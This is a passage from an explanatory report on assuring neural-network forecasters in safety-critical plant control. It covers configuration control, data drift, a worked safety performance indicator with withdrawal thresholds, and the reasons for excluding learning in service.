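Engineers need *configuration control*, a record of every item that affects the system's behaviour and every change to it, so that they know which version the evidence describes. Adelard includes the training and test data, the training process and the final model. The IET adds hardware, operating systems and third-party libraries, because the same weights may give slightly different results, or run more slowly, on different software.

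Changes elsewhere in the plant may also make the forecasts worse. For example, if technicians replace the cooling-flow meter with a better one that responds faster, its readings will differ from those in the training data. Adelard warns that keeping the justification up to date may take much more work than for conventional systems, and may be feasible only where engineers expect few changes. Engineers should estimate this work before deciding to use an oracle.

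### Drift and a worked performance indicator

An oracle's performance can change even if nobody modifies the oracle. The National Academies describe three causes of a mismatch between training data and real use. The training data may omit part of the operating domain, a simulator may differ from reality, or cases that used to be rare may become common. Adelard also mentions sensor wear. Training on more varied data can make a network less sensitive to such changes, but may make it less accurate in normal conditions.

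An improvement to the plant can cause such a mismatch. The forecaster in the earlier example misses 1% of pump failures and 20% of blockages. Each type occurs 0.1 times a year, so it misses 10.5% of cooling failures overall. If better pumps cut pump failures to 0.025 a year, blockages make up 80% of the remaining failures and the miss rate rises to 16.2%. The plant is slightly safer, because missed failures fall from 0.021 to about 0.020 a year, but any safety argument that relied on a miss rate of 10.5% is no longer valid.

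A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement linked to a claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim may no longer hold. Counting trip demands would be too slow a way to check the claim that bad advice causes at most 0.1 of them a year. If the true rate tripled to 0.3 a year, the first demand would still take more than three years on average to appear.

The engineers can instead count the dangerous recommendations that the guard rejects, counting at most one per batch so that a single problem isn't counted many times. The guard misses one in 500, so 50 dangerous recommendations a year would lead to about 50/500 = 0.1 trip demands a year if every missed one caused an upset. Fifty a year is 12.5 every three months, so the engineers decide to withdraw the oracle if the three-month count reaches 13.

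Suppose the trial averaged 5 events in three months. If the events are independent and the rate stays the same, chance would produce 13 or more in only about one three-month period in 500. If drift raised the average to 25, the count would reach the threshold of 13 in more than 99% of periods. Three months at that rate would add only about 25/500 = 0.05 expected trip demands, so the engineers would probably detect the drift before it caused one.

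A low count may mean that the guard's heat measurement has drifted and the guard is no longer detecting dangerous recommendations. The engineers therefore need to check the guard separately, for example by comparing the unreacted fraction it calculates with the fraction measured in a laboratory sample from each batch.

They should also decide in advance what else will make them withdraw the oracle and return to the conventional controller:

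- The trip acts after a recommendation from the oracle, until an investigation finds the cause.
- The recipe, a supplier or a sensor changes before anyone has reviewed the effect on the oracle.
- The installed network differs from the approved version.
- The guard or trip is out of service.
- Monitoring data are missing for long enough that the engineers can't tell whether the indicator has reached its threshold.

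### Why engineers usually exclude learning in service

A network that keeps learning in service could adapt to new equipment and gradual wear without a new release. The National Academies argue that systems in an "open world", where new kinds of objects and events keep appearing, have to adapt continually. A self-driving car, for instance, has to cope with types of vehicle that did not exist when its developers trained it.

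However, Adelard explains that engineers would have to show that every behaviour the network might later learn is safe, which is infeasible in most cases. Adelard would therefore restrict such learning to applications that can tolerate any behaviour.

The reactor's guard is not enough on its own to make the forecaster such an application. In the worst case, all of the forecaster's roughly 526,000 recommendations a year could become dangerous, and a guard that misses one in 500 would let about 1,050 through. The argument therefore needs evidence about the network as well as the guard, and that evidence would go out of date with each update.

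The system can adapt without the network in control learning by itself. The continuous improvement that the National Academies describe involves collecting data on each new type of object, retraining the system and checking the result. At the reactor, developers could retrain a separate copy on recent batches and let it make forecasts that aren't used for control. Once the copy had passed the full set of tests, the engineers could install it with its weights fixed. Each improvement would take longer to reach the plant, but the engineers would know which version was in control and what evidence supported it.
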